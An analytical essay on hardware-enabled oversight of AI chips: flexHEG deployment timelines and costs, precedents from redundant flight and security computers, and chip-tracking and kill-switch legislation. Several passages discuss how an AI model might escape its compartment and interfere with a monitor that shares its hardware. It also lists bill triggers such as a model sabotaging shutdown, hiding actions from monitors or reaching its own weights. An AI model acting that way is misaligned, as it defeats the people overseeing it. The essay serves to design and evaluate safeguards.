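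An add-on device avoids this penalty as long as it doesn't slow the accelerator down. A device that only measures power use can stay in place for years, but a replacement network card has to be upgraded when traffic exceeds its capacity. Performance per chip rises faster than performance per dollar because newer chips cost more. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but is roughly 200 times as fast. A guarantee processor of fixed speed could recheck only a shrinking share of each new accelerator's work. This would matter most for small violations, which take far larger samples to catch.

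### From a new design to most of the chips in use

Petrie and Aarne estimate the deployment lag for integrated hardware in two stages. Adding the feature to all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. After that, the new accelerators would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the older ones in frontier AI development:

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at the fastest

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at the slowest

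The forecast period starts when the accelerator's manufacturer begins serious work. The length of the first stage is a rough guess because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules, though some sources say a major change takes it three years. Ansari uses estimates by Aarne and colleagues that add up to between 5.5 and eight years, so the two forecasts mostly overlap. They aren't independent, since Aarne worked on both.

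The second stage relies on data about Nvidia's chips from Epoch AI, which show how quickly a new generation can take over. In early 2023, the Ampere generation provided 86% of the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips. A year later its share was 47%, and by the end of 2024 it was 21%, while the newer Hopper generation had reached 77%. Ampere's share fell because companies had bought so many faster chips. The combined computing power of the Ampere chips was still only about 8% below its peak.

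This dilution depends on how quickly the total grows. Suppose that every accelerator sold after a certain date has the safety feature, nobody retires an old one, and the total stock of computing power grows by a factor of G each year. After t years, the share without the feature is:

G^(−t)

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the stock grows at the same rate, the share of computing power on chips without the safety hardware falls to 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. It reaches 10% after about 2.5 years, but would take 5.7 years if growth slowed to a factor of 1.5. Growth has already slowed from a factor of about six in 2023, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a further slowdown would lengthen their estimate.

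Even a small share of the world's AI chips can provide a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total computing power of all AI chips sold so far at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. The largest known AI data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million. If today's chips became only 6% of the world's total, they would still match about ten such data centres, less any chips that had broken or been scrapped. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. A developer planning a secret training run would need only some of them.

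Old designs also stay on sale after new ones appear. Blackwell chips were already outselling the H100 and H200 at the start of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, yet buyers spent almost $19 billion on the two older chips that year. The count of years until coverage should therefore start when the last design without the safety hardware leaves the market, which could be a year or more after the first design with it arrives.

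### Faster routes to deployment

Petrie and Aarne think retrofitted hardware or a firmware update could be ready sooner, within two to four years if integration is straightforward. Neither would have to wait for companies to replace their accelerators.

| Route | Estimated time | Accelerators already in use | Help needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | 3.7–7.9 years | Not covered | The accelerator's designer | Slow to spread |
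| Retrofitted hardware | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Covered where the device fits | Data-centre operators, and sometimes the makers of the parts it replaces | Easier to detach |
| Firmware | About a year for simple licensing, by Petrie's 2024 estimate, and 2–4 years for fuller checks | Covered if they have the right security features | Whoever signs the firmware | Depends on security built for other purposes |
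| Software in a trusted execution environment | Near term | Covered on supported servers | The operator | The owner can run something else |

These routes can be taken in sequence. Petrie and Aarne suggest writing the automatic checks as ordinary software first, since fewer people would need special equipment to work on them. Most of that work could later move to a guarantee processor that received the same data. In the meantime, regulators would have some evidence, though not enough to satisfy a suspicious rival state.

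The quicker routes also have gaps in coverage. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's version of confidential computing was in early access and supported only one server at a time. It worked with AMD and Intel processors, but not with Nvidia's own Grace processor. A frontier training run can use thousands of servers, so even ready-to-install software couldn't yet verify the runs that mattered most.

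The engineering effort itself looks modest. Petrie and Aarne's roadmap has four parts:

- A tamper-evident enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years.
- Studying existing network cards and designing an open-source guarantee processor would take 12 to 44.
- A system for recording and verifying the accelerator's operations would take about 24.
- Software to check those records against the rules would take at least 14.

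The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, which a large chipmaker could staff easily. This excludes combining the parts and installing them in data centres, and Petrie and Aarne consider integration at short notice the main uncertainty. If integration proved difficult, deployment would have to wait for accelerator designers to build the device into a new chip.

The work would continue after the first version. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that adapting the checks to new AI technology could remain slow and expensive, although AI programming tools might reduce the cost. Part of the fixed cost would therefore recur with each generation.

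### The 2027 target

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies were planning enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030, and developers might still be using the equipment in them after 2030. If safety hardware was not ready in time to be installed in these data centres, the machines running the most dangerous models might not have it.

By their own estimates, integrated hardware could not have met that date. If a chipmaker had started in April 2025, its new accelerators would have replaced the older ones between early 2029 and early 2033. A retrofit or firmware update could have arrived between 2027 and 2029, but only if a well-funded project had started immediately and integration had gone well.

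At the end of 2026, large-scale deployment in 2027 looks very unlikely. Ansari rates guarantee processors as still needing R&D, and the early flexHEG projects are no longer active. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends a publicly funded research programme, either modelled on DARPA's or run by a dedicated organisation. A technology needs that kind of programme several years before mass production.

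If a manufacturer started at the beginning of 2027, then by the same estimates integrated hardware would be in place between autumn 2030 and late 2034, and a retrofit between 2029 and 2031. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has already begun shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips, so an integrated guarantee processor would have to go into a later generation. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies could plan, build and fill another round of data centres before the first accelerator with such a processor went on sale.

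### If every new accelerator included the device

Supporters can reply that the volume problem disappears if the law requires the device or if the few dominant chipmakers adopt it. They are right about volume. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Broadcom would ship 385,000 units in about six weeks, enough to bring the cost of a $100 million design down to 1% of the price of a $26,000 accelerator. Spread over a full year's shipments, the design would cost about $31 a chip, so the supplier could afford a new one every year.

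According to Epoch AI's figures, total spending on AI chips was about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and $100 million is less than 0.2% of that. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, so decisions by these five companies could cover most of that computing power.

A universal requirement would also make buyers more willing to pay, because a developer that accepted a 5% cost would not fall behind if its competitors paid it too. Smaller chipmakers would have more difficulty. A firm that spent $100 million designing its own device and sold 10,000 accelerators would add $10,000 to the cost of each. An open-source guarantee processor that several firms could build into their chips would spread the design cost, though each firm would still have to adapt and test it.

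The delay is harder to reduce. A chipmaker's full cooperation could shorten the design stage considerably, but it wouldn't add safety hardware to accelerators already sold. To shorten the second stage, governments would have to make owners retire those accelerators. At 2025 prices, a GB300 provides the computing power of one H100 for about $11,000. Replacing the equivalent of 15 million H100s would cost roughly $170 billion, or nearly three times what buyers spent on all AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. Replacing them would also use up chip production that companies wanted for expansion, so they would resist strongly.

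A cheaper option is to regulate large clusters of chips that lack the safety hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third report in the flexHEG series, suggests that an international body could require extra reporting and oversight for these clusters, or prohibit them. The body would first have to decide which chips count as relevant to AI, whether to exempt consumer graphics cards, and how large a server room must be to count as a data centre. A broad exemption for consumer cards could give a determined developer another source of unmonitored computing power.

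The report distinguishes "comprehensive deployment", on all chips above some level of performance, from "targeted deployment" for particular uses or users. Targeted deployment would spread the design cost over fewer devices. If only data centres covered by one treaty needed the device, and they held 20,000 accelerators, a $100 million design would add $5,000 to each, or 19% of the price of an H100. Governments might accept that for a treaty they badly wanted, but they would then depend on inspectors to find any accelerators outside the agreed sites.

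The best response to the coverage problem is to control where models can run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips with the safety hardware could prevent models trained on them from being used anywhere except on other approved chips. If training the most capable models requires the newest accelerators, adding the hardware to those accelerators could cover these models without equipping every older chip. This would not cover models trained before the hardware was introduced. It would also fail if developers found ways to train equally dangerous models on older chips, which is more plausible while so many of those chips are still in use.

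## Computers built for safety and security, and why some lasted

Lisp machines and the Connection Machine lost their customers partly because ordinary computers became good enough and cost less. Airlines, banks and armies often accept older or slower computers for some jobs if those machines fail less often or protect secrets better, so this equipment is a closer precedent for AI oversight hardware. Much of it has moved towards commodity parts, but some custom parts remain.

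### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

The Space Shuttle carried five identical computers. During launch and re-entry, four of them ran the same software on the same data. If one sent a wrong command, the other three could overpower it in the hydraulic machinery that moved the control surfaces. This protected the crew if a computer broke, but a programming mistake would have affected all four at once.

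Chevers writes in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that a review panel objected to this risk in the 1970s. Apollo astronauts had an analogue control system as well as a digital computer, and could also fire the thrusters directly. The Shuttle had no direct manual control.

NASA's main software had more than 400,000 words of code, and testing every path through it would have taken over 10,000 years of computer time. NASA could add more checks to this software, pay for a complete second version, or write a smaller backup. Humphrey and Price, in a companion paper to Chevers's, say a full second version would have cost too much. NASA chose the smaller backup, hired a different contractor to write it, and loaded it onto the fifth computer.

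The backup followed what the main computers were doing but took control only if the crew switched it on. It received a small amount of data from them, which it compared and checked for plausibility. It couldn't send any data back, so a fault in the backup couldn't spread to the main software. An AI oversight device could likewise observe a machine through a one-way connection and stop it through a separate one.

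The backup program became more complex over time. The first version had about 12,000 words of code, but the version for orbital flights, which had to navigate as well as steer, had almost 100,000. To save money, the engineers reused data from tests of the main software. In one test, the two programs agreed closely, but both were wrong. The error wouldn't have had a major effect on the flight, but the backup team did more of its own analysis afterwards.

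The backup also delayed the first launch. Jack Garman recounts in a paper on NASA's engineering website that on 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the scheduled lift-off, the backup wouldn't start properly alongside the main software. A timing error in the main software caused the problem. NASA launched two days later. Chevers says later analysis showed that the mission could have flown successfully with the error.

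NASA had planned to remove the backup after the test flights. But engineers kept finding errors in the main software, roughly in proportion to how much code they had changed, and the errors declined only slowly. NASA therefore kept the backup, which never had to take control in 30 years of flights. AI developers change their software much more often than NASA did, so they have at least as much reason to keep an independent check.

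### How much a second safeguard helps

Engineers often use the beta-factor model to estimate how much protection they lose when two safeguards can fail for the same reason. If p is the chance that one safeguard misses a problem, and β is the share of those misses that come from a common cause, then:

chance that both miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of problems. If they are independent, they both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If 20% of the misses share a cause, that cause defeats both safeguards 2% of the time, and each misses another 8% for its own reasons:

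0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or 2.64%

| Share of misses with a common cause | Chance that both safeguards miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 1.40% |
| 20% | 2.64% |
| 50% | 5.25% |
| 100% | 10.00% |

Adding a third safeguard with the same common cause of failure barely helps. The share missed by all three falls only to 2.05%, compared with 0.1% for three independent safeguards. This is why NASA gained more from running different software on the fifth computer than it would have from a fifth copy of the main program.

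Shared causes of failure matter even more when the safeguards are good. If two safeguards each miss 1% of problems and 20% of those misses share a cause, about 0.21% of problems get past both, which is about 20 times the 0.01% for independent safeguards.

The model suggests that an oversight system shouldn't share a chip design with the system it oversees. If a monitor runs on the same type of accelerator as the AI model, a flaw that lets the AI model escape its compartment might also let it interfere with the monitor, so the monitor could fail when people needed it. Using a different chip for the monitor would remove that particular cause of failure.

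This conflicts with one of the arguments for integrated hardware. Petrie and Aarne expect a guarantee processor to be hardest to tamper with if it is on the same chip as the accelerator. But it would then also share the accelerator's factory, and perhaps its design tools and power supply. A separate device would share less with the accelerator but be easier to detach.

Using a different chip doesn't help if both systems make the same mistake for a reason unrelated to the chip. A monitor that is a copy of the model it watches may overlook the same harmful plan on any hardware. β is also hard to measure, and the β model suits accidents better than attacks. Someone who finds a flaw in one of two identical devices will use it on both, so β could be close to 100% for that attack.

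### Three processors in the Boeing 777

Boeing took the idea of different hardware further than NASA had. The 777, which entered service in 1995, has three main flight computers, and pilots' commands normally pass through them to the control surfaces. According to Flight International, the three computers share a design, but each contains three "lanes" with different processors and separate power supplies. The processors were commercial products from Intel, Motorola and AMD. A flaw in Intel's chip might disable one lane in every computer but should leave the other two lanes working.

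All nine lanes do the same calculations. The lanes in each computer compare their results and shut down one that disagrees (Bartley, 2001, *Boeing B-777*). The three computers then compare their commands and use the middle value. If they calculated 4, 5 and 50 degrees for a control surface, it would move to 5 degrees. Airlines can fly the aircraft indefinitely with one failed lane, so the extra hardware also means they don't have to cancel flights to repair it.

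The Boeing 777 has other backups too. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) lists triple redundancy in electrical power, hydraulic power and communications. If all the flight computers fail, the pilots can send commands along an analogue path that bypasses them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Boeing's Seventh Wonder* (1995). The last resort is a mechanical link to two wing panels and the part of the tail that adjusts pitch.

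Boeing's reliability targets seem to allow for common causes. Siewiorek and Narasimhan, in *Fault-Tolerant Architectures for Space and Avionics Applications*, report that the chance of losing one of the three data links was to be no more than 10^-5 per flight hour, and the chance of losing all three no more than 10^-11. If the links were independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour would be:

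10^-5 × 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-15

The target for losing all three was therefore 10,000 times as high as independence would predict.

The software is less varied than the processors. Pilgrim, an engineer at the company that made the flight computers, wrote in an online discussion that the original plan was to use three programming languages. The company ended up using only Ada. Siewiorek and Narasimhan say that Boeing used three compilers, which translate code into a chip's instructions, but gave them all the same source code. A mistake in that code could affect all nine lanes.

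Separate programming teams wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, since they would have worked from the same requirements. Siewiorek and Narasimhan cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 programs written separately from one specification failed together more often than independent errors would explain. Boeing concentrated on getting the requirements right, while Airbus relied more on variety, using different software teams and tools and a second, simpler type of processor.

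For AI oversight, this means buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers would still leave a major shared source of failure if all three ran the same rules. The parties would need to test the rules as thoroughly as the chips.

The 777's flight computers also show that a safety device doesn't always need a large market. Boeing has delivered almost 1,800 of the aircraft, with about 5,400 flight computers in total, excluding spares. That is fewer than the 7,000 or so Lisp machines sold by 1988. But the flight computers' makers could buy commercial processors, and a flight computer is a small part of an airliner's price. Airlines also can't replace one with a cheap office computer, because regulators wouldn't let the aircraft fly.

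### When the parts go out of production

Commercial processors have a disadvantage in equipment that has to last, because chipmakers replace their products long before the equipment is retired. Siewiorek and Narasimhan put the working life of an aircraft at 25 years or more, and Boeing predicted that the last 777 it built would still be flying after 50 years.

Another 777 computer, which handles cockpit displays and flight planning, used pairs of AMD 29050 processors that constantly checked each other. AMD stopped developing that family of chips in 1995, the year the aircraft entered service. Aviation Today's *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward* (2003) reports that the second version of the computer used a different chip, the HI-29KII. The chip's name suggests that it was a compatible replacement.

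NASA had a similar problem with equipment on the ground. In 2002 it was still using Intel 8086 processors, introduced in 1978, to test the Shuttle's booster rockets before launch. It bought a load of outdated medical equipment to get the 8086 chips inside, according to Deseret News' *NASA calls eBay to get old parts*. It was also looking for old circuit boards and 8-inch floppy-disk drives. NASA planned to replace the testing system for $20 million, but until then a failed chip could have grounded the Shuttles.

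The story soon became exaggerated. A spokeswoman for the contractor that ran the Shuttle fleet told IT World Canada that the company looked at eBay to find out who had parts, but that it didn't bid in the auctions. None of the parts went into the Shuttles themselves.

NASA could salvage 8086s from old medical equipment because the chip had sold so widely. Guarantee processors would not be used in other equipment, so their owners would have to stockpile spares. If 2% of 100,000 devices failed each year, five years of replacements would require about 10,000 spares, which is manageable. Aircraft parts have to be available for decades, but the period is shorter here because data centres replace accelerators much sooner than airlines replace aircraft.

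Salvaged parts would also be a poor choice for oversight, because a regulator would have to know whether a previous owner had tampered with a chip. That is much harder to test than whether an old chip works, which was all NASA needed to know.

### Tandem's move to standard processors

Tandem Computers avoided this kind of dependence on old chips by changing processors several times. It introduced its NonStop computers in 1976 for banks and other organisations that couldn't afford interruptions. Each system had at least two processors with separate memories, and an important program ran as a pair:

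1. The active copy did the work and regularly sent a record of its progress to a backup copy on another processor.
2. The processors exchanged frequent messages to show that they were working.
3. A processor that detected an error in its own operation stopped immediately, so it couldn't send out false data.
4. When the messages stopped, the backup copy continued from the last recorded point.

A customer withdrawing money from a cash machine might notice a short delay, or nothing at all.

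Tandem designed its own processors at first. In 1991 it began selling NonStop computers with processors from MIPS, whose chips other computer makers also used. Software translated old programs for the new processors, so customers didn't have to rewrite them. Compaq bought Tandem in 1997, and Hewlett-Packard bought Compaq in 2002. Hewlett-Packard moved NonStop to Intel's Itanium processors in 2005 and later to x86, the family of processors in most ordinary servers.

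NonStop computers came to use less custom hardware over time. In the main MIPS models, two processors ran the same instructions while special circuits compared the results. Tandem also designed the network that connected the processors. The x86 models use standard processors and a type of network that other companies sell. Most of what makes NonStop unusual is now in its operating system and database software.

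NonStop lasted because customers were paying for a computer that kept running and didn't care much which chip was inside. An oversight system that has to survive accidental faults could last in the same way, with its rules and records moving to new hardware, if its designers didn't tie them to one processor. But NonStop's customers want their computers to work, whereas an owner who wanted the monitoring to fail could replace the software.

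### Two layers of commercial encryption

The NSA, the agency behind the Clipper chip, has also moved towards commercial products. It has long designed encryption equipment specially for the US government, but its Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets departments protect secret information with products sold more widely. NSA policy makes the programme the first option for departments to consider.

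The agency's main condition is a second layer of encryption. A department might encrypt a message with one company's product and then encrypt the result with another's, so anyone who intercepts it has to get through both layers. The NSA requires the two layers to use different components, which is a practical way to reduce β. If one product has a flaw, the other should still protect the message.

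Both layers may still fail from the same cause. A briefing by Dunker and Green, *Commercial Solutions for Classified*, says that both can use IPsec, a standard method for encrypting internet traffic. Two companies' versions of IPsec probably won't contain the same programming mistake, but a weakness in the method itself could affect both.

Speed is a large part of the appeal. The NSA says a department can have a layered system working in months rather than years, because the products already exist. The agency still writes the approved designs, approves the components, vets the companies that assemble the systems and keeps a register of installations. An NSA (2012) leaflet explains that the agency also kept its government-built equipment for needs that commercial products can't meet.

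An inspectorate could organise AI oversight in a similar way. It might require power readings from one company's instruments and network records from another's, connect them according to an approved design, and register each data centre that used them. This would take much less time than designing a chip. However, an AI developer that wanted to break a rule would have access to both layers.

### Small devices that stayed special

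Some computers stayed separate from ordinary hardware because their main purpose is to keep a secret from whoever has physical access to them. They resemble AI oversight hardware more closely than flight computers do.

A hardware security module, such as the nShield card, holds cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. When a customer types a PIN into a cash machine, the bank's module can check it without showing it to the bank's staff. Companies that issue website certificates keep their signing keys in similar devices, because a thief with those keys could impersonate almost any website.

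An ordinary server could do the same calculations faster, but its administrators could copy the keys. Security standards also require banks and certificate companies to use certified devices for some of this work. The modules use standard commands, so a customer can often change manufacturers without rewriting much software, although moving the keys can be difficult. The task has hardly changed in decades, and manufacturers can usually add better ciphers with an update.

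Apple put a small secure processor called the Secure Enclave into the iPhone in 2013. It is on the phone's main chip but has its own software and protected memory. Among other things, it checks the passcode and limits how often someone can try to guess it.

The limit does most of the work for a short passcode. A six-digit code has a million possible values. Apple designed each check to take about 80 milliseconds, so a thief who could keep guessing would need:

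1,000,000 × 0.08 seconds = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

A thief who gets only ten guesses at a randomly chosen six-digit code has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking the phone. Ordinary software could also enforce that limit, but a thief might be able to copy the phone's storage and reset the count after each attempt. A separate processor with its own protected memory makes that much harder.

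Apple can spread the cost of designing the iPhone's secure processor over the more than 200 million iPhones it sells each year. Even a $100 million design would add less than 50 cents to each phone sold in one year, compared with about $31 for a guarantee processor on each of Google's TPUs. Phone buyers also benefit from the secure processor because it protects their own photographs and bank accounts.

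These devices can still be broken into. Companies have sold police forces tools that get around the guessing limits on some iPhones. Apple can respond with an update or a change to the next model, and customers replace their phones every few years anyway.

### Whether AI oversight meets the same conditions

These systems survived for somewhat different reasons:

| System | Who wants it | Task | What stayed custom |
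|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle computers | NASA | Stable for each stage of flight | Flight software and the independent backup |
| Boeing 777 flight computers | Airlines and regulators | Very stable | The computers around the commercial processors |
| NonStop | Banks and other large organisations | Stable | Mostly the operating system and database |
| Layered encryption | Government departments | Stable | Approved designs, plus special equipment for some needs |
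| Hardware security modules | Banks and certificate companies, partly because of security standards | Narrow and stable | The sealed device and its key storage |
| Phone secure processors | Phone makers and their customers | Narrow and fairly stable | A small part of a mass-market chip |

Every system in the table had a fairly stable task and a buyer who wanted it to work. Large production volume wasn't necessary, since there were only a few Shuttles. It mattered more for the phone's processor, which has to be cheap.

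The biggest difficulty for AI oversight hardware is that its task keeps changing. The physics of flying a 777 hasn't changed since 1995, so engineers could test the flight computers thoroughly and leave most of their work unchanged. But AI developers release new models every few months and keep changing how they train them. A device that limits the number of operations used in training would become less useful if developers got more of a model's ability from extra computation after training.

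Some oversight tasks change much less than others. Holding a signing key, counting down the time left on a licence and cutting the power are almost as narrow as checking a passcode, so a small custom device could plausibly do them for many years. Deciding whether a training run breaks the rules, or whether an agent's plan is dangerous, needs frequent updates and more computing power, so it fits better on ordinary hardware or a programmable part of the device.

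Certification would also be easier if the custom part were small. A certificate gives buyers a reason to keep using a device, but it can delay repairs, because a laboratory may have to examine the repaired version again. Owners then have to choose between certified software with a known flaw and repaired software without a certificate. If the certificate covered only the keys, counters and power switch, engineers could change the monitoring rules without repeating the whole examination. The parties would still need a way to approve the rules.

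Willing buyers are harder to find, since a developer gains little from a device that reports the developer's violations. But a developer that fears spies will steal its models has a reason to buy sealed hardware that protects keys and controls outgoing data. Regulators could add oversight functions to that hardware, although the developer might then prefer a version without them.

How much a device can cost depends on how many accelerators it covers. A device attached to every accelerator has to be cheap, like the phone's processor, while a gateway for a whole data centre could be priced more like a flight computer. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators at $26,000 each has $2.6 billion of chips, so a $1 million gateway would add about 0.04% to that cost. The manufacturer might need to sell only a few hundred gateways.

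AI oversight also has an advantage over flight control, because the machine can usually stop. A training run can normally pause and resume from its last saved copy, whereas a 777 can't shut down over the ocean. Many spacecraft enter a "safe mode" when something goes wrong, pointing their solar panels at the sun and waiting for instructions, but Siewiorek and Narasimhan note that engineers disable this response during critical moments such as entering orbit. Where hospitals or power companies depend on an AI model, though, the operator would need a safe replacement ready before the oversight device could cut the model's power.

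## Dependence on one supplier or one government

An oversight device can become useless while every circuit in it still works. Its manufacturer may close, the people who approve its updates may lose their keys or refuse to sign, or a government may repeal the law that made data centres install it. Each loss has a different effect:

| Loss | What keeps working | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | Devices already installed | Nobody can buy spares, or devices for new accelerators |
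| The holder of the signing keys | Devices that need no further approval | Updates end, and licensed chips stop when their licences run out |
| The law | All the equipment | Owners can remove it, stop reporting or buy chips without it |

Losing the manufacturer causes damage gradually, as new accelerators without the device make up a growing share of the total, but losing the key holder causes damage much faster. If licences last three months, every licensed chip stops working within three months, no matter how many companies can still make it.

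Stolen keys are worse in one respect, because the device goes on working and gives no sign that it now obeys somebody else.

A single organisation can have more than one of these roles. Nvidia designs its accelerators and signs their firmware, while the United States government decides where the company may sell them. A bill in Congress would also give the government a say in how the chips transmit information about their owners.

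### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a bill meant to stop smugglers from diverting exported AI chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original May 2025 version with the one a House committee approved in March 2026. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the main clauses in full.

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
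| Exported chips need a "chip security mechanism" | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| The Commerce Department makes companies report possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| The department assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| The department requires the stronger mechanisms, if it finds them appropriate | It must | It may, up to two years after the assessment |

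The stronger mechanisms might therefore arrive four years after the bill became law. Four years isn't especially slow compared with the deployment estimates for custom hardware, but it is a long time for a software update.

The bill doesn't require special hardware. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, a hardware feature or a physical measure such as an inspection. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip hadn't been diverted, the company would have a reasonable time for checks and repairs before it had to tell the department. Rehman's best criticism is that the bill describes the inspections only as "periodic", and owners who know when the inspectors are coming can move chips into or out of the building first. The department could also keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, but wouldn't have to.

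The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. It was still a proposal on 2 December. The next day, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put it in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, but they have passed one every year for half a century.

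### Detecting diverted chips

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that officials lose track of chips after shipment. Brian Mast, the House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman, who supports the act, said that if the United States exports advanced chips, "we need confidence that they don't end up in the hands of the Chinese ..." (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips weakened to satisfy export rules had reached China through grey markets since October 2022.

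Investigators can sometimes detect diversion without a signal from the chip. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, Asianet Newsable reported. But investigators found that scheme after billions of dollars had been involved, and the prosecution doesn't show how many other schemes they missed. A check on every exported chip would at least identify those that had stopped responding.

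In October 2026, Nvidia called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae. Its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, had called the remedy "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff were more confident in private. According to his account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster isn't a neutral witness, but his account is easier to believe because Nvidia announced two weeks later that some overseas customers would have to use its tracking software.

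Some practical objections apply even if Nvidia can build the feature. CSIS points out that many data centres have little or no connection to the internet, sometimes for security reasons, and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A missing signal is therefore weak evidence of smuggling. If 2% of a million legally held chips were offline during a check, officials would have to account for 20,000 missing signals that had nothing to do with smuggling.

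CSIS recommends that the agency that enforces export controls get more staff and investigators, and that NIST review the technology before Congress requires anything. The extra staff would be useful whether or not the bill passes.

### Back doors and kill switches

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that such chips could reveal their location or let somebody disable them remotely. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any back door.

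David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, went further in a company blog post that August, writing that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He argued mainly that a built-in control would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and he cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

Reber's argument applies much better to an off-switch than to the Chip Security Act, which would help officials find a chip but not disable it. Still, a foreign customer has limited ways to confirm that a chip does nothing beyond what its maker discloses. Nvidia's design is a trade secret, so Beijing had to either trust what Nvidia said about the H20 or investigate the chip itself.

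Other governments may have similar doubts. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* says a tracking requirement would give an "impression of deepening U.S. government control over the American AI stack". CSIS compares chip buyers to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because its software might let the United States keep some control over it. Cost was another reason, so the comparison shows that buyers care about foreign control, but not how much.

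CSIS expects chip companies in Europe and Israel to benefit if buyers lose confidence in American products. That seems unlikely to happen quickly at the top of the market, because they all sell far fewer accelerators than Nvidia. China is a more serious alternative supplier. It has used earlier export controls to justify investment in its own chipmakers, and it would have no reason to build an American reporting system into their products. The system would no longer cover the data centres of customers who switched.

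### Licences to operate

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Infobae reports that advanced processors would need licences to operate, and each would have to verify its licence before connecting. He hasn't published the bill's text, so it isn't clear how long a licence would last or who would issue it.

A chip that fails a location check keeps working while an official makes enquiries, but a chip that can't renew its licence stops. If chips needed licences, a data centre in Malaysia that had bought them legally would depend on the licensing authority for as long as it used them. If that authority was part of the US government, a new administration could shut the data centre down by letting the licences expire.

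American chip policy has changed often enough to make this worry reasonable. The government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then reversed the decision in 2025. That December, it agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China, although none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Six months later, Nvidia had halted its H200 shipments and Congress was considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. If the approved chips had arrived with expiring licences, their owners could have lost the use of them within a year of buying them legally.

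Even if Nvidia held the keys, the US government might still have influence over them. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, during a scandal over his ties to a former executive of a customer suspected of smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it directly. A foreign government deciding whether to trust Nvidia's keys would probably consider this.

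### The AI Kill Switch Act

A second bill would give the government power over AI models without requiring any new chip. U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It would apply to an AI system only if its development used more than $100 million of computing power, at cloud prices, and its operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

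These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down. They could do all this with software on their existing servers. The secretary of Homeland Security could order them to act after incidents such as these, if they happened outside structured testing:

- a model sabotages an instruction to shut it down or hides its actions from a monitor
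- unintended behaviour by a model kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage
- a model gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the government's order and officials would then verify that it had done so. The government wouldn't hold a switch of its own, which partly satisfies Senator John Kennedy's demand in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*: "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch." But a company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company covered, 25 days of refusal could cost as much as a year's revenue from the model. A much larger company could afford to refuse for longer.

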